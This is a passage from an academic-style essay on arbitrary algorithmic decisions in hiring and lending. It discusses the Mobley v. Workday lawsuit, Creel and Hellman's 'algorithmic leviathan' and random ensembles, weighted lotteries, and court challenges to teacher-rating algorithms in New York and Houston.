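The plaintiffs in *Mobley* have struggled to get data. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that she also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records, because Workday did not legally control them. Some of the customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.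 She did order Workday to produce its reports to the government about its own workforce. Kim and Eisler treat such legal obstacles as secondary to the lack of information, but in *Mobley* legal rules are part of the reason the information is missing.

The claims have nevertheless survived. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had agreed with that reading. Judge Lin rejected that argument on March 6, as Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. New plaintiffs have joined the suit, which now alleges race, sex, age and disability discrimination under federal law and includes further claims under California law.

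One disability claim concerns gaps in employment history, a criterion that looks neutral. The plaintiffs allege that the software can treat these gaps as signs of illness, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Judge Lin dismissed an earlier version in March, when the complaint did not explain how the tools could detect the plaintiff's cancer and asthma, but she let the amended version proceed on June 22. That decision was narrow because the dispute was over whether the plaintiffs had permission to add the new allegations, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood show in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. No court has yet found that the software works as alleged. In the June ruling, Lin also dismissed a race claim that an Asian American plaintiff had added without asking permission,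 and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer in its own right.

The plaintiffs asked on September 14 to proceed as a class. On November 10, Workday opposed them and also asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday disputes that there was a "unified policy", arguing that two companies built the three disputed features, that the features were trained on different data, and that each customer configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. It adds that plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

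Workday's comparison of employers would damage the plaintiffs' case if it holds up, because software that was switched off cannot have caused a rejection. A long run of rejections also proves little by itself. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through its system in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, about one person in 3,000 would get no offer from 100 applications. Among people with half that chance, about one in 50 would get none. With millions of applicants, many people would have a record like Mobley's even if the software worked perfectly.

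### The same complaint without a group

Suppose discovery showed that Workday's AI had given Mobley a low score 100 times because it misread the layout of his résumé, that every employer had relied on the score, and that the fault affected all races, ages and sexes equally.

The "unified policy" would be easier to prove than it is now, but the race, sex and age claims would fail. Judge Lin listed a significant disparate impact on a protected group as the first requirement for such a claim. She said that applicants seeking a court order against the practice need not show they were qualified, because their injury was having to compete on an unequal footing. But that inequality had to come from a discriminatory system, and in this version the system is not discriminatory. A disability claim could survive if the layout fault were related to Mobley's disability. Otherwise he would have no claim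 under the laws he now relies on, even with proof of 100 mistaken rejections.

Kim and Eisler do not say otherwise, since their claim covers only directional disparities. *Artificial Sameness*, their separate manuscript on harms of convergence, argues that existing discrimination law is poorly suited to detecting those harms. Convergence means that decisions that would once have varied become alike. Like monoculture, it need not involve arbitrariness, since employers may all adopt the same well-designed skills test. Decisions can also be arbitrary without converging. If 100 employers use a tool that scores people at random, every decision is arbitrary, but one employer may accept an applicant whom another has refused. The imagined version of Mobley's case involves both arbitrariness and convergence, because the layout fault makes each refusal arbitrary and the shared software repeats the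 refusal across employers.

### Protecting the groups that algorithms create

The legal scholar Sandra Wachter would extend discrimination law to cover more groups. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), she considers the groups that algorithms create when they sort people by patterns in data. Some are familiar, such as dog owners, while others consist of people who click or scroll in a similar way and do not know they have anything in common. Wachter accepts that these groups differ from those the law traditionally protects, which often share a history of disadvantage or a trait that people cannot change. But she argues that membership can be just as inescapable in practice, because people cannot leave a group if they do not know it exists, if they cannot find out how the system defines it, or if the definition keeps changing. She calls such characteristics artificially immutable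 and thinks the law should protect people from the resulting harm.

Her proposal would help with many irrelevant criteria. Applicants with two-column résumés could count as a group even if they were evenly spread across races and sexes, and the employer would then have to justify rejecting them. But the protection would depend partly on the criterion being secret. If the employer announced that it accepted only one-column résumés, applicants could easily comply, so the trait would no longer be immutable, even though the rule would be just as irrelevant to the job.

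The problem is harder when a person belongs to no definable group. If a tool accepts a file on Monday and refuses an identical file on Tuesday, no feature of the file separates the people it accepts from the people it refuses. A lawyer could define the group as everyone the tool refused, but only after the decisions, and every selection procedure would then create a group with a selection rate of zero. Predictive multiplicity raises a similar problem. A developer can train a second model and list the people on whom the two models disagree, but those people may share no other trait, and a third model would produce a different list.

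Wachter's approach also needs a way to tell which groups are wrongly excluded. A typing test creates a group of slow typists, and an employer hiring typists is right to reject them. The obvious way to distinguish them from applicants with two-column résumés is to ask whether the criterion is relevant to the job. But a court could ask that about a single applicant's rejection, without first identifying a group the applicant belongs to.

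## The view that arbitrariness is wrong only when it is shared

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that applicants are not generally entitled to be judged by relevant criteria. A court that asked whether a criterion was relevant would be assuming that they are. In Creel and Hellman's view, an employer who rejects someone for a pointless reason does not wrong that person, provided that other employers decide in other ways. It becomes wrong when the same pointless reason shuts a person out of much of an important field, such as employment or lending. Creel and Hellman borrow the term "algorithmic leviathan" for an automated system that makes uniform judgments across such a field.

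### What a rejected applicant could mean by "arbitrary"

Creel and Hellman give the example of a hiring manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. An applicant wearing brown ones would call this arbitrary. They examine what she might mean, looking for a version of the complaint that applies to algorithms and doesn't reduce to some other complaint. They consider only decisions for which nobody has set specific criteria in advance, as is usual in hiring and lending.

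Someone who calls a hiring decision arbitrary might mean that it was unpredictable. People need to plan, but Creel and Hellman doubt that this gives them a right to predictable employers. An employer who advertises her criteria may owe something to applicants who spent time pursuing the job because of the advertisement, though even that is uncertain. Creel and Hellman imagine an employer who interviews three people with the advertised qualifications, realises during the interviews that she had misunderstood what the job requires, and hires someone with other qualities. The employer does not seem to have wronged the three, even though they relied on the advertisement.

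If the applicant means that the decision followed no rule, her complaint seems not to apply to algorithms, since an algorithm is a set of rules. Even a program with a random element follows a procedure that someone else could reproduce. But this reply depends on a program without a deliberate random element treating identical files identically, and Privacy International got different scores for the same CV on the same platform, though nobody there had chosen to randomize them. Creel and Hellman could still answer that such a platform is just a poor tool for finding good employees, which is the complaint they take most seriously.

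A third possibility is that nobody could explain the decision to her. US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse a loan. Creel and Hellman think these reasons serve to discourage lenders from using race or sex, show borrowers what to improve, and let people correct mistakes, such as a recorded bankruptcy that never happened. A lender could serve all three purposes without using a rule simple enough for a borrower to understand, so the requirement need not imply that borrowers are entitled to such a rule.

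The remaining complaint is that the decision was unreasonable. A decision can be unreasonable given the aims of the public, the applicant or the employer. If employers had a duty to serve the public or the applicant, the wrong would be breaking that duty, and calling the decision arbitrary would add nothing. Creel and Hellman therefore use the employer's own aims as the standard, so that a decision is arbitrary if it comes from a tool ill-suited to what its user wants.

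Two conditions make this definition stricter. First, to show that a tool is ill-suited, the applicant has to show that the employer could have used another method that would do better overall. One mistaken refusal is not enough, because every tool makes mistakes. Second, the test depends on the evidence the employer had at the time, so an employer who had good grounds to trust a tool did not act arbitrarily, even if the tool later turned out to be bad.

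Creel and Hellman's definition of arbitrariness is narrower than dependence on an irrelevant feature. A filter might reject two-column résumés but otherwise pick better employees than anything else the employer could buy. Layout has nothing to do with the job, but using the filter serves the employer, so it is not arbitrary in their sense. It becomes arbitrary once the employer has good evidence that an equally cheap filter reads both layouts. The definition also excludes predictive multiplicity. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Creel co-wrote, adopts the same definition and concludes that a model chosen from a set of equally good ones cannot be arbitrary, even if another model in the set would have accepted the applicant.

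### Why nobody has a right to a well-chosen tool

To show that the employer wronged her, the applicant has to claim that it owes it to her to pursue its own interests efficiently. Creel and Hellman find that a very odd duty. An employer who uses a bad filter loses good employees, which is normally its own concern. They accept that employers should take applicants' interests into account, but that is different from a duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. They conclude that employers have no general obligation to use non-arbitrary methods.

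The argument works against an applicant who complains only that the employer was inefficient. It is less convincing against one who objects that the employer denied her a job for no reason, a harm it could easily have avoided. Taking her interests into account might well require the employer to avoid such harm. Other writers therefore hold that even a single arbitrary refusal is wrong.

Creel and Hellman also consider the principle that like cases should be treated alike. The principle might require the employer to apply its rule consistently. A layout filter does this, since it rejects everyone whose résumé has two columns. The principle might instead concern the content of the rule. People are alike or unalike only for some purpose: a tall man and a short woman who make widgets equally well are alike for a widget factory but not for a men's basketball team. If the factory's software picks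 her and passes over him, it fails to treat like cases alike. But this shows only that the software is worse than it could be at finding widget makers, and Creel and Hellman have already denied that he has a right to better software.

They allow several exceptions, in which the wrong comes from something other than arbitrariness. An employer may wrong applicants by breaking a promise to use certain criteria, or by inviting them to rely on criteria it then ignores. Someone who took a degree because employers in the field demanded it might have such a claim. Criminal courts have a duty to be accurate because so much is at stake for the defendant. An employer who rejects a qualified applicant because of her race wrongs her, whether or not the rejection is arbitrary. Using race or sex to predict another trait is wrong even when the two are correlated and the prediction serves the employer's aims.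 They grant, however, that asking employers for rational criteria may help to expose hidden discrimination.

In effect, this view is a philosophical defence of employers' freedom under Title VII to use an even-handed but useless rule, as long as only one or a few employers use it.

### Ten employers and one filter

In the earlier résumé example, 200 of the 1,000 applicants in the even pool use two columns. If all 1,000 apply to ten employers that share one filter, all ten refuse the same 200 people for their layout, for a total of 2,000 refusals.

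Now give each employer a different quirk. One dislikes two columns, another a certain typeface, a third a certain file name, and so on. Each quirk hits 20% of the applicants, and being hit by one makes an applicant no more or less likely to be hit by another. Each employer still refuses about 200 people for nothing, so the total is still about 2,000. But the chance that one person is hit by all ten quirks is

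0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million.

| Employers refusing the applicant for an irrelevant reason | One shared filter | Ten independent quirks (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 people | 107 people |
| One to four | 0 | 860 |
| Five to nine | 0 | 33 |
| All ten | 200 | 0.0001 |

If the employers' quirks are independent, almost every applicant is arbitrarily refused by at least one employer, but practically nobody is refused by all ten. If the employers share a filter, the same 200 people are arbitrarily refused by all ten, and the other 800 by none. In an intermediate case, five employers buy from one vendor and five from another. If the two vendors' quirks are independent, 4% of the applicants, or 40 people, are refused by all ten.

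A disparate-impact test would not detect the difference, as long as each quirk is equally common in both groups. An auditor who visited the ten employers separately and counted mistaken refusals would also miss it, because each employer's count is the same either way. Someone would have to follow the same applicants from one employer to the next to see the concentration.

### From exclusion to wrong

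Creel and Hellman say that losing access to most jobs or most loans seriously damages a person's life, and that such damage needs a justification. An arbitrary tool, in their sense, cannot provide one because it does not serve even the employers who use it. They do not say that 2,000 harmless refusals become harmful when added together.

The argument has the same structure as a disparate-impact claim, except that the burden requiring justification is an individual's exclusion from a whole field, not a disparity between groups. Creel and Hellman worry about even one person whom the tools persistently misjudge. They call this person an "algorithmic Job", after the biblical figure who suffers repeated undeserved misfortunes. They do not have to find out what the excluded people have in common, a difficulty for Wachter's proposal.

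Creel and Hellman also answer critics who say that, if a group may be defined afterwards, any imperfect tool is unfair to the "group" of people it misjudges. They agree that misjudging such a group once is not unfair. They object to repeated misjudgment, which does not depend on defining a group afterwards. When ten employers share a filter, anyone who knows that the first refused an applicant because of the layout of her application can predict that the other nine will refuse her too.

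Creel and Hellman do not fully defend their claim that exclusion is bad, which they say would take an article or a book. They point to several moral theories that would condemn it because it stunts people's capacities, limits their freedom, leaves them among the worst off or creates a social hierarchy. Creel has since attempted a defence in a manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan (2026) summarise in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. She relies on contractualism, the theory that an arrangement is wrong if someone it affects could reasonably reject it. She argues that people shut out by a shared system could reasonably reject it if a feasible and cheap alternative would reduce the exclusion and not merely move it to others. Hedden and Raghavan are unconvinced, partly because a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of people without one whichever tools employers use.

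A tool that works well can fail the test too. Creel and Hellman count a tool as non-arbitrary as long as it helps a company achieve its own aims, but a company's profit may not be a good enough reason to keep someone out of an entire field. Suppose a credit model predicts defaults accurately and every lender uses it. A borrower rated just below the cut-off then can't borrow from anyone, and the lenders can say only that refusing her is profitable. Whether that justifies excluding her depends on how much of the field the model covers and how important the field is. Creel and Hellman think the concern is even more serious if one system affects several areas of life, as a credit score does when it affects jobs and insurance as well as loans.

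Arbitrariness therefore has a smaller part in Creel and Hellman's theory than the title of their article suggests. The harm comes from exclusion, and arbitrariness removes one possible excuse for it. This division is reasonable, but it leaves open who is responsible, and Creel and Hellman say more about how to break the pattern of exclusion than about who is to blame for it. According to the first half of their argument, the first employer to buy the two-column filter wrongs nobody, yet the tenth does exactly the same thing. If any one employer stopped using the filter, the 200 applicants would gain at most one extra chance. The vendor, which knows how many employers it serves, may be easier to hold responsible than any of its customers.

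### Drawing a model at random

Finding the people whom a tool has wrongly rejected and letting them in is not a workable remedy, because if anyone could identify them reliably, the tool would not have rejected them. Creel and Hellman would also make it illegal for one company's algorithms to dominate a sector, but they doubt that this is enough, because rival companies often train their models on the same data and might still reject the same people. Models trained on ImageNet, a public collection of 14 million labelled photographs, tend to share its peculiarities. Many rely so heavily on background texture that they mistake a squirrel on a wet stone for a sea lion. The data used to train medical algorithms comes disproportionately from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York.

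They therefore recommend random ensembles, an idea they take from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. The developer keeps a set of about equally good models and picks one at random for each decision.

In the paper's example, ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. The best model shortlists nine of the ten, including Alice, but misses Juan. Another model shortlists Juan but misses Alice. Each makes one error in 1,000, so each is 99.9% accurate (the paper prints 99.99%), and the employer has no reason of its own to prefer either. The developer ordinarily keeps only one. If ten employers use the model that misses Juan, all ten shortlist Alice and reject Juan.

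If each employer instead draws one of the two models with equal probability, Alice and Juan can each expect to make five shortlists. Provided that the draws are independent, the chance that all ten employers refuse Juan is

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

or about 0.1%, and the same is true of Alice. The employers make just as many mistakes as before, because each of them still misses exactly one qualified person. They simply stop making all the mistakes about the same one. In the terms of Creel's later argument, the refusals move from Juan to Alice about half the time, but exclusion from everything nearly disappears.

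Creel and Hellman describe a third, slightly worse model that misses both Bob and Carmelita. If each employer draws from all three models with equal probability, the chance that Juan is refused ten times falls to about one in 59,000. But the average number of qualified people each employer misses rises from one to one and a third, and Bob and Carmelita, whom neither of the better models misses, may now be refused.

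Creel and Hellman see another advantage in choosing randomly between models instead of adding random noise to one, because everyone on the shortlist is then there because some good model rated them suitable. They also think hiring software tends to seem more precise than it can be, since people can be good employees in many ways and the data record only some of them.

The random ensemble makes a decision depend on a draw unrelated to merit, so it seems to repeat the arbitrariness it is supposed to cure. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish the two by using "randomness" only for variation that someone deliberately introduces and controls. The developer of a random ensemble chooses which models qualify and how often to use each, whereas nobody chose the scores that Privacy International's identical candidates received.

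### A broader case for lotteries

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that fairness often requires a lottery even when only one institution is deciding. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea that a person has a claim to a good if fairness gives her some entitlement to it, because of need, desert or merit. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them outright overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives the loser at least a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of her claim. He adds that a claim still counts when someone else's is slightly stronger, so unequal claims call for a weighted lottery.

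In its simplest form, the weighted lottery draws one winner at a time. If cᵢ is the strength of person i's claim, her chance in a given round is

wᵢ = cᵢ ÷ (sum of the claims still waiting).

With one job and three applicants whose claims are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the chances are 45%, 30% and 25%. An ordinary ranking would give the job to the first applicant every time.

Weaker candidates sometimes win a lottery, so Jain and colleagues also tested a partial lottery, in which the strongest claims succeed automatically and only people near the cut-off enter the draw. With 250 places for 1,000 people, for instance, the top 125 get places outright, and the next 250 compete by weighted lottery for the other 125. In a simulation with normally distributed claims, the partial lottery lowered expected utility (here, the expected share of chosen people who turn out to be good choices) by about 2%. When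 there were more than two decision-makers, it reduced the systemic exclusion rate, the proportion of people whom all of them refuse, by more than 20%.

They also tried lotteries on Swiss records from 2003, using models to choose which unemployed people should get help by predicting who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. The top quarter of the predictions were right only 63% of the time. One of their lotteries closely resembles a random ensemble. They retrained a model 11 times on different samples of the data, gave places to everyone whom all 11 versions put in the top quarter, and filled the remaining places by a draw in which each person's odds depended on how many versions had chosen them. With one type of model, this put 32% of the places into the draw and lowered the success rate only from 64.3% to 64.1%. When predictions are this weak, the ranking near the cut-off reflects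 very little knowledge about who needs help most.

This defence of randomising is in tension with the first half of *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, although Creel is an author of both. If the best candidate for a vacancy has a claim to it on merit, an employer that rejects her for her résumé's layout overrides that claim, even if every other employer would interview her. Someone who accepts Broome's theory therefore has a reason to think that a single arbitrary refusal can be unfair. Creel and Hellman's own argument for random ensembles doesn't need Broome's theory, because it depends only on the harm of exclusion from a whole field.

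### What a lottery costs

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome's weighted lotteries with the case of two patients who need the same medicine, one to save his life and the other to save a finger. A lottery weighted by their claims would sometimes give the medicine to the second patient, which Hooker thinks would be very unfair. Jain and colleagues answer this objection with the partial lottery, which leaves very strong and very weak claims out of the draw. They also rule out lotteries in criminal justice, where a court has to judge each defendant on the facts and not against other defendants.

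Hedden and Raghavan go further, pointing out that Broome gives no real argument for weighted lotteries beyond finding them plausible, and that fairness may simply require giving a job to the person with the strongest claim. Even if a weighted lottery were ideal, an imperfect lottery could be worse than none. For example, if two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, hiring the stronger one outright comes closer to that than tossing a coin.

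This objection is a good reason not to randomise carelessly, but it barely applies to the case of Alice and Juan. They are equally qualified, the two models are equally accurate, and the employer loses nothing by alternating between them. The objection becomes serious as developers add worse models to spread the refusals more widely. Creel and Hellman reply that a lottery matters most when the tool is poor. If a tool finds only two or three of ten qualified people, it would be best to improve it, but until someone does, it is better to spread its many errors around than to have the same people bear them every time.

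### Whether people would accept one

A lottery may also be unpopular. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 358 American adults about what an institution should do when two equally good models disagree about someone. Respondents compared up to six options, two at a time. They picked a human expert in 79.5% of the comparisons that included one, and a random choice in 27.9% of those that included it. They liked randomising less than ignoring the disagreement and keeping the original model.

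That last preference is puzzling because, as Meyer and colleagues observe, a random choice is mathematically no different from a model whose decision you cannot foresee if you face the system only once. They suggest that people may imagine facing the system repeatedly, or may value a fixed model for being predictable and accountable. People may also think that a machine that can learn from data should be able to find the best answer.

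The figures are weaker evidence about random ensembles in hiring than they appear. The survey's eight scenarios included detecting tumours and removing fake reviews, tasks that have a right answer and don't allocate anything scarce. Jain and colleagues recommend lotteries only for scarce goods. When Meyer and colleagues asked an open question before listing any options, respondents often proposed a random choice for airline seat upgrades, which are scarce. Each scenario also concerned a single system, so respondents didn't have to compare a lottery with being rejected by ten employers in a row.

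Learning that an equally good model would decide some cases differently did not significantly change how fair respondents thought a system was overall. This fits Creel and Hellman's view fairly well. Meyer and colleagues mention the possibility that only systematic arbitrariness is a fairness risk, but also that respondents may not have fully understood the problem.

The respondents' favourite option, a human expert, would be hard to provide if models disagreed about a large share of applicants. Human inconsistency is also not a good substitute for a designed lottery. Jain and colleagues note that judges disagree with one another and with their own past decisions, but social biases can still concentrate bad outcomes on the same marginalised people.

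A rejected applicant may object, more personally, that she deserves a reason. Creel and Hellman reply that an employer can have a good reason for holding a lottery, because it is a fair way to distribute chances. That explains the procedure, but it does not tell Alice why this employer refused her. The employer could explain the result from whichever model it drew, but the next employer may draw another model and give her a different explanation. Creel and Hellman say one purpose of an explanation is to help people improve their chances, and conflicting explanations would make that harder. With a fixed model, Juan would get the same explanation ten times, which is more useful only if it identifies something he can change.

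### Whether the draws would be independent

The 0.1% figure for Alice and Juan depends on ten separate draws. If a vendor drew one model for each applicant and sent the resulting score to all ten employers, Juan's chance of being refused everywhere would be 50%. Separate draws do not require separate vendors. As Hedden and Raghavan point out, a single shared algorithm can itself be random, so one vendor could supply every employer and still make a new draw for each application.

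Existing products may do the opposite. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a vendor that scored job applicants on how they played a set of online games, using records from 2018 to 2022. The vendor had 42 models that more than one company used, and an applicant who met the same model twice with the same game results got the same score. It also stored those results and reused them for any new application within 330 days. Drawing a new model for each employer would only partly help such an applicant, because every model would score the same performance, including any mistakes she made because she was tired or had a bad connection. In the records, more people were rejected everywhere they applied than would have been if the decisions had been independent.

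For the draw to help an applicant, the models must also disagree about that applicant. Juan does well because half the models accept him. An applicant whom only one model in ten accepts still has a 35% chance of refusal by all ten employers, and an applicant whom none accepts gains nothing. There are more than 3.2 million ways to choose ten people from 25 qualified applicants, all equally good for an employer that only wants qualified people. But *Allocation Multiplicity* reports a healthcare case study in which Jain, Wang and their co-authors sampled equally good models and found that their selections did not represent the full range of options. The models repeatedly passed over the same people. One cause is that the available features and past data can lead every accurate model to rate some qualified people as risky.

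A random ensemble is therefore a better remedy for predictive multiplicity than for an irrelevant criterion that all the models share. If the software that prepares the résumés turns every two-column file into a blank page, every model in the set will receive that blank page. In ten independent draws from a hundred such models, each model drawn would reject the same 200 people.

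## The view that an arbitrary decision wrongs the person even once

On Creel and Hellman's account, the first employer to buy a useless filter wrongs nobody. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) disagree in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*. They accept that American law often leaves companies free to decide for bad reasons, and that companies that do so should in theory lose out to competitors. But they argue that people would not accept an employer or lender who chose by tossing a coin or by the colour of an applicant's sneakers, because such a decider takes neither the decision nor the person seriously. When the stakes are high enough, they say, a decider must be able to justify its method to the people it judges, and it may make little difference that those people could apply elsewhere.

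### The protection that bureaucracy gave

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think decision-making software should be compared with an organisation's formal procedures. Defenders of algorithms often compare it with individuals instead, arguing that people are inscrutable too and frequently more biased. But organisations rarely leave hiring, lending or admissions to one person. They use formal rules and several officials with set roles, and they adopted these procedures partly because individuals are subjective and inconsistent. A good bureaucracy also decides openly, uses relevant information and lets people challenge mistakes. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, whom Barocas and his colleagues quote, points out that institutions demand reasons because human deciders are inscrutable and prone to error. An employer therefore can't excuse an inscrutable program by saying that managers are inscrutable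 too.

Automation can remove this protection even when programmers only translate an existing rule into code. The code applies the rule consistently, but it uses only the facts that somebody created a field for. In one system for deciding who should get a state-provided carer, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. A caseworker could have seen that the answer defeated the purpose of the question.

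Models that imitate human decisions have a different weakness. An essay grader that gives higher marks for sophisticated vocabulary may match teachers' marks fairly well, because good writers tend to know more words, but it doesn't measure whether the essay is coherent or true.

Training a model to predict an outcome, such as job performance, seems to answer the charge of arbitrariness better, because each criterion then counts only as far as it predicts that outcome. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan test this with the example of a track coach who picks runners by sneaker colour. If the slow runners in one squad merely happened to like red, the coach has overfitted and has no real reason for his choice. But suppose the only supplier makes small sizes in red and large ones in blue, and runners with bigger feet are faster. Colour then predicts speed reliably until the supplier changes its colours,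 which the coach may be unable to foresee.

Allowing only criteria that cause the outcome, as some critics propose, is too strict. A salesperson's past results do not cause her future ones, but they are good evidence of the ability that does. A fast runner rejected for having small feet can make the simpler complaint that the coach could have timed her. Nobody has to collect every relevant fact, since doing so costs money and can be intrusive. But applicants are often willing to supply the missing fact themselves, and an employer whose system gives them no way to do so has a weaker case for citing cost.

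### What comparing groups leaves out

Narayanan (2025), one of the three, has since gone further. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, he argues that comparing groups has crowded out the question of what a decider owes to each person. His example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Even if ProPublica had found no gap, a defendant could still object, without comparing himself to anybody, that the state was jailing him for a crime he had not committed, or that he had no real way to challenge his score.

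Narayanan thinks group comparison became dominant because it gives engineers a tractable mathematical problem, gives lawyers an established body of law to apply, and appeals to most people's sense of injustice. It also suits companies that sell hiring software. They advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders check whether its scores predict job performance. Journalists who tested Retorio, a tool that scores video interviews, got much higher scores for the same video after digitally adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face.

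He believes such tools harm people even when outcomes don't differ between groups, mainly because it is demeaning to have to perform for a machine and guess which tricks will work. Employers use them mostly for lower-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers who build them. His objection to the tools is fair, but it is only partly about arbitrariness, because an accurate video test would also make candidates perform for a machine. A filter that silently discards two-column résumés is arbitrary but requires no performance.

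His point about missing procedures applies better here. People often get no explanation of an automated decision and no appeal against it, because both need staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. Narayanan gives the example of the Netherlands, where a scandal over the use of an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud brought down the government in 2021.

### What the duty could rest on

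Creel and Hellman could accept much of this and still hold that nobody has a right to a well-designed test. Answering them requires identifying a duty that the employer owes to the applicant herself. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention the stakes, the decider's power, the special position of government and respect for the person, but don't settle how much each contributes. Creel and Hellman's example of a hiring manager who interviews only people in purple shoelaces is a good case for testing these considerations.

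The duty is clearest for public officials. An official acts on behalf of everyone and shouldn't decide by personal taste, such as a liking for purple, and a citizen usually can't turn to another government instead. But these reasons don't apply to the manager if she works for a private firm.

Stakes and power do matter for private firms, but both depend on the applicant's other options. Losing one interview does little harm to an applicant if plenty of other employers would interview her, and a firm has little power over someone who can work elsewhere. An argument from stakes or power alone therefore tends to reduce to Creel and Hellman's view, although it does cover a single employer that dominates its area, such as a mine in a town with no other work.

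An argument based on respect is more promising, because it applies however many competitors the firm has. The applicant spent an evening on her application because the firm had invited her to show that she could do the job, but the manager judged her by her shoes. She can resent that even if nine other firms interview her.

However, respect requires much less than a well-designed test. A firm that bought a résumé filter in good faith, and doesn't know that it discards two-column files, has made a mistake but hasn't slighted anybody. It begins to slight applicants when someone points out the fault and it doesn't bother to fix it, though it could do so cheaply. So the firm needs some job-related reason for using the filter and has to listen when an applicant shows that the reason fails, but it doesn't have to buy the best filter on the market. Creel and Hellman's argument does not refute this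 weaker duty.

The eccentric manager is also a problem for the definition of arbitrariness that both sides use, which measures a criterion against the decider's own goals. If the manager wants to be surrounded by purple laces, her rule serves her goal and is not arbitrary under this definition, yet the applicant's complaint is the same as before. Defending that complaint requires the claim that advertising a job fixes the purpose of the decision, and that applicants may expect a judgement about the work. This seems right for a firm with a thousand employees, but it is less convincing for someone choosing a singer for her own band, where taste is a large part of the job's purpose.

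### A teacher's score in New York

American law already requires some decision-makers to give reasons, regardless of whether a group is affected. A useful test of each rule is to apply it to a case where the file is accurate but the criterion is irrelevant. For example, an employer's software correctly reads a truthful résumé, and the employer rejects it for having two columns.

New York courts can set aside a state agency's action as arbitrary and capricious if the agency took it "without sound basis in reason or regard to the facts". In *Matter of Lederman v King* (2016), a judge of the Supreme Court in Albany County, which is a trial court, applied that standard to an algorithm. Sheri Lederman had taught in the Great Neck school district since 1997. The state gave teachers a growth score out of 20, based on how their pupils' progress on state tests compared with that of similar pupils.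 She got 14 for 2012–13, rated "Effective", and 1 for 2013–14, rated "Ineffective". Her pupils' results had hardly changed. In the first year 68.75% met the state standard in both English and maths, and in the second 61.1% did in English and 72.2% in maths, against a state average of 31%. She could not appeal administratively.

The state replied that Lederman was confusing achievement with growth, and that 26 of her 32 pupils had done less well than similar children. The distinction is sound, but pupils at the top of the scale had little room to grow. One had scored 394 in third-grade maths, in the 100th percentile, and the model predicted 399 for the next year. The child got 64 questions right and two wrong, for a score of 377, and Lederman's growth score for that pupil was 27 out of 100.

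Justice Roger McDonough ruled for her. He cited the evidence that the model was biased against teachers with very strong or very weak pupils, the effect of her small class, and the unexplained fall in her score from 14 to 1. He found it most telling that the state had fixed in advance the share of teachers in each category. According to one of her experts, 7% would be rated "Ineffective" every year, even if pupils across the state improved dramatically.

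None of these grounds concerns race or sex. They include an unstable result and an irrelevant criterion, a quota that makes one teacher's rating depend on how other teachers did. Arbitrary-and-capricious review can therefore apply even when the person's file is accurate. If a New York agency refused applications because of their column layout and could not explain why, the applicants would have a good argument under *Lederman*.

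McDonough vacated only Lederman's score for that year. He declined to judge the whole system because the state had since introduced an appeal and suspended the scores' use in employment decisions through 2018–19. Education Week (2016) reported that this was apparently the first time a court had sided with a teacher in a dispute over evaluation methods, but said the ruling was not all that far-reaching. Lederman also won partly because the state barely answered her experts on several points, so a court might uphold a formula that was better defended.

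### The Houston teachers

Houston's teachers relied on the US Constitution and did less well on the question of relevance. Between 2011 and 2015 their school district rated them with EVAAS, a model owned by the software company SAS that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. The rating depended on a ratio:

index = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures the statistical uncertainty of the estimate. An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories, so −2.01 and −1.99 received different ratings, though the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them. The district aimed for at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective to leave, but between 20% and 25% left in each of three years.

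In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas distinguished the complaint that nobody could check the scores from the complaint that the scores did not measure good teaching.

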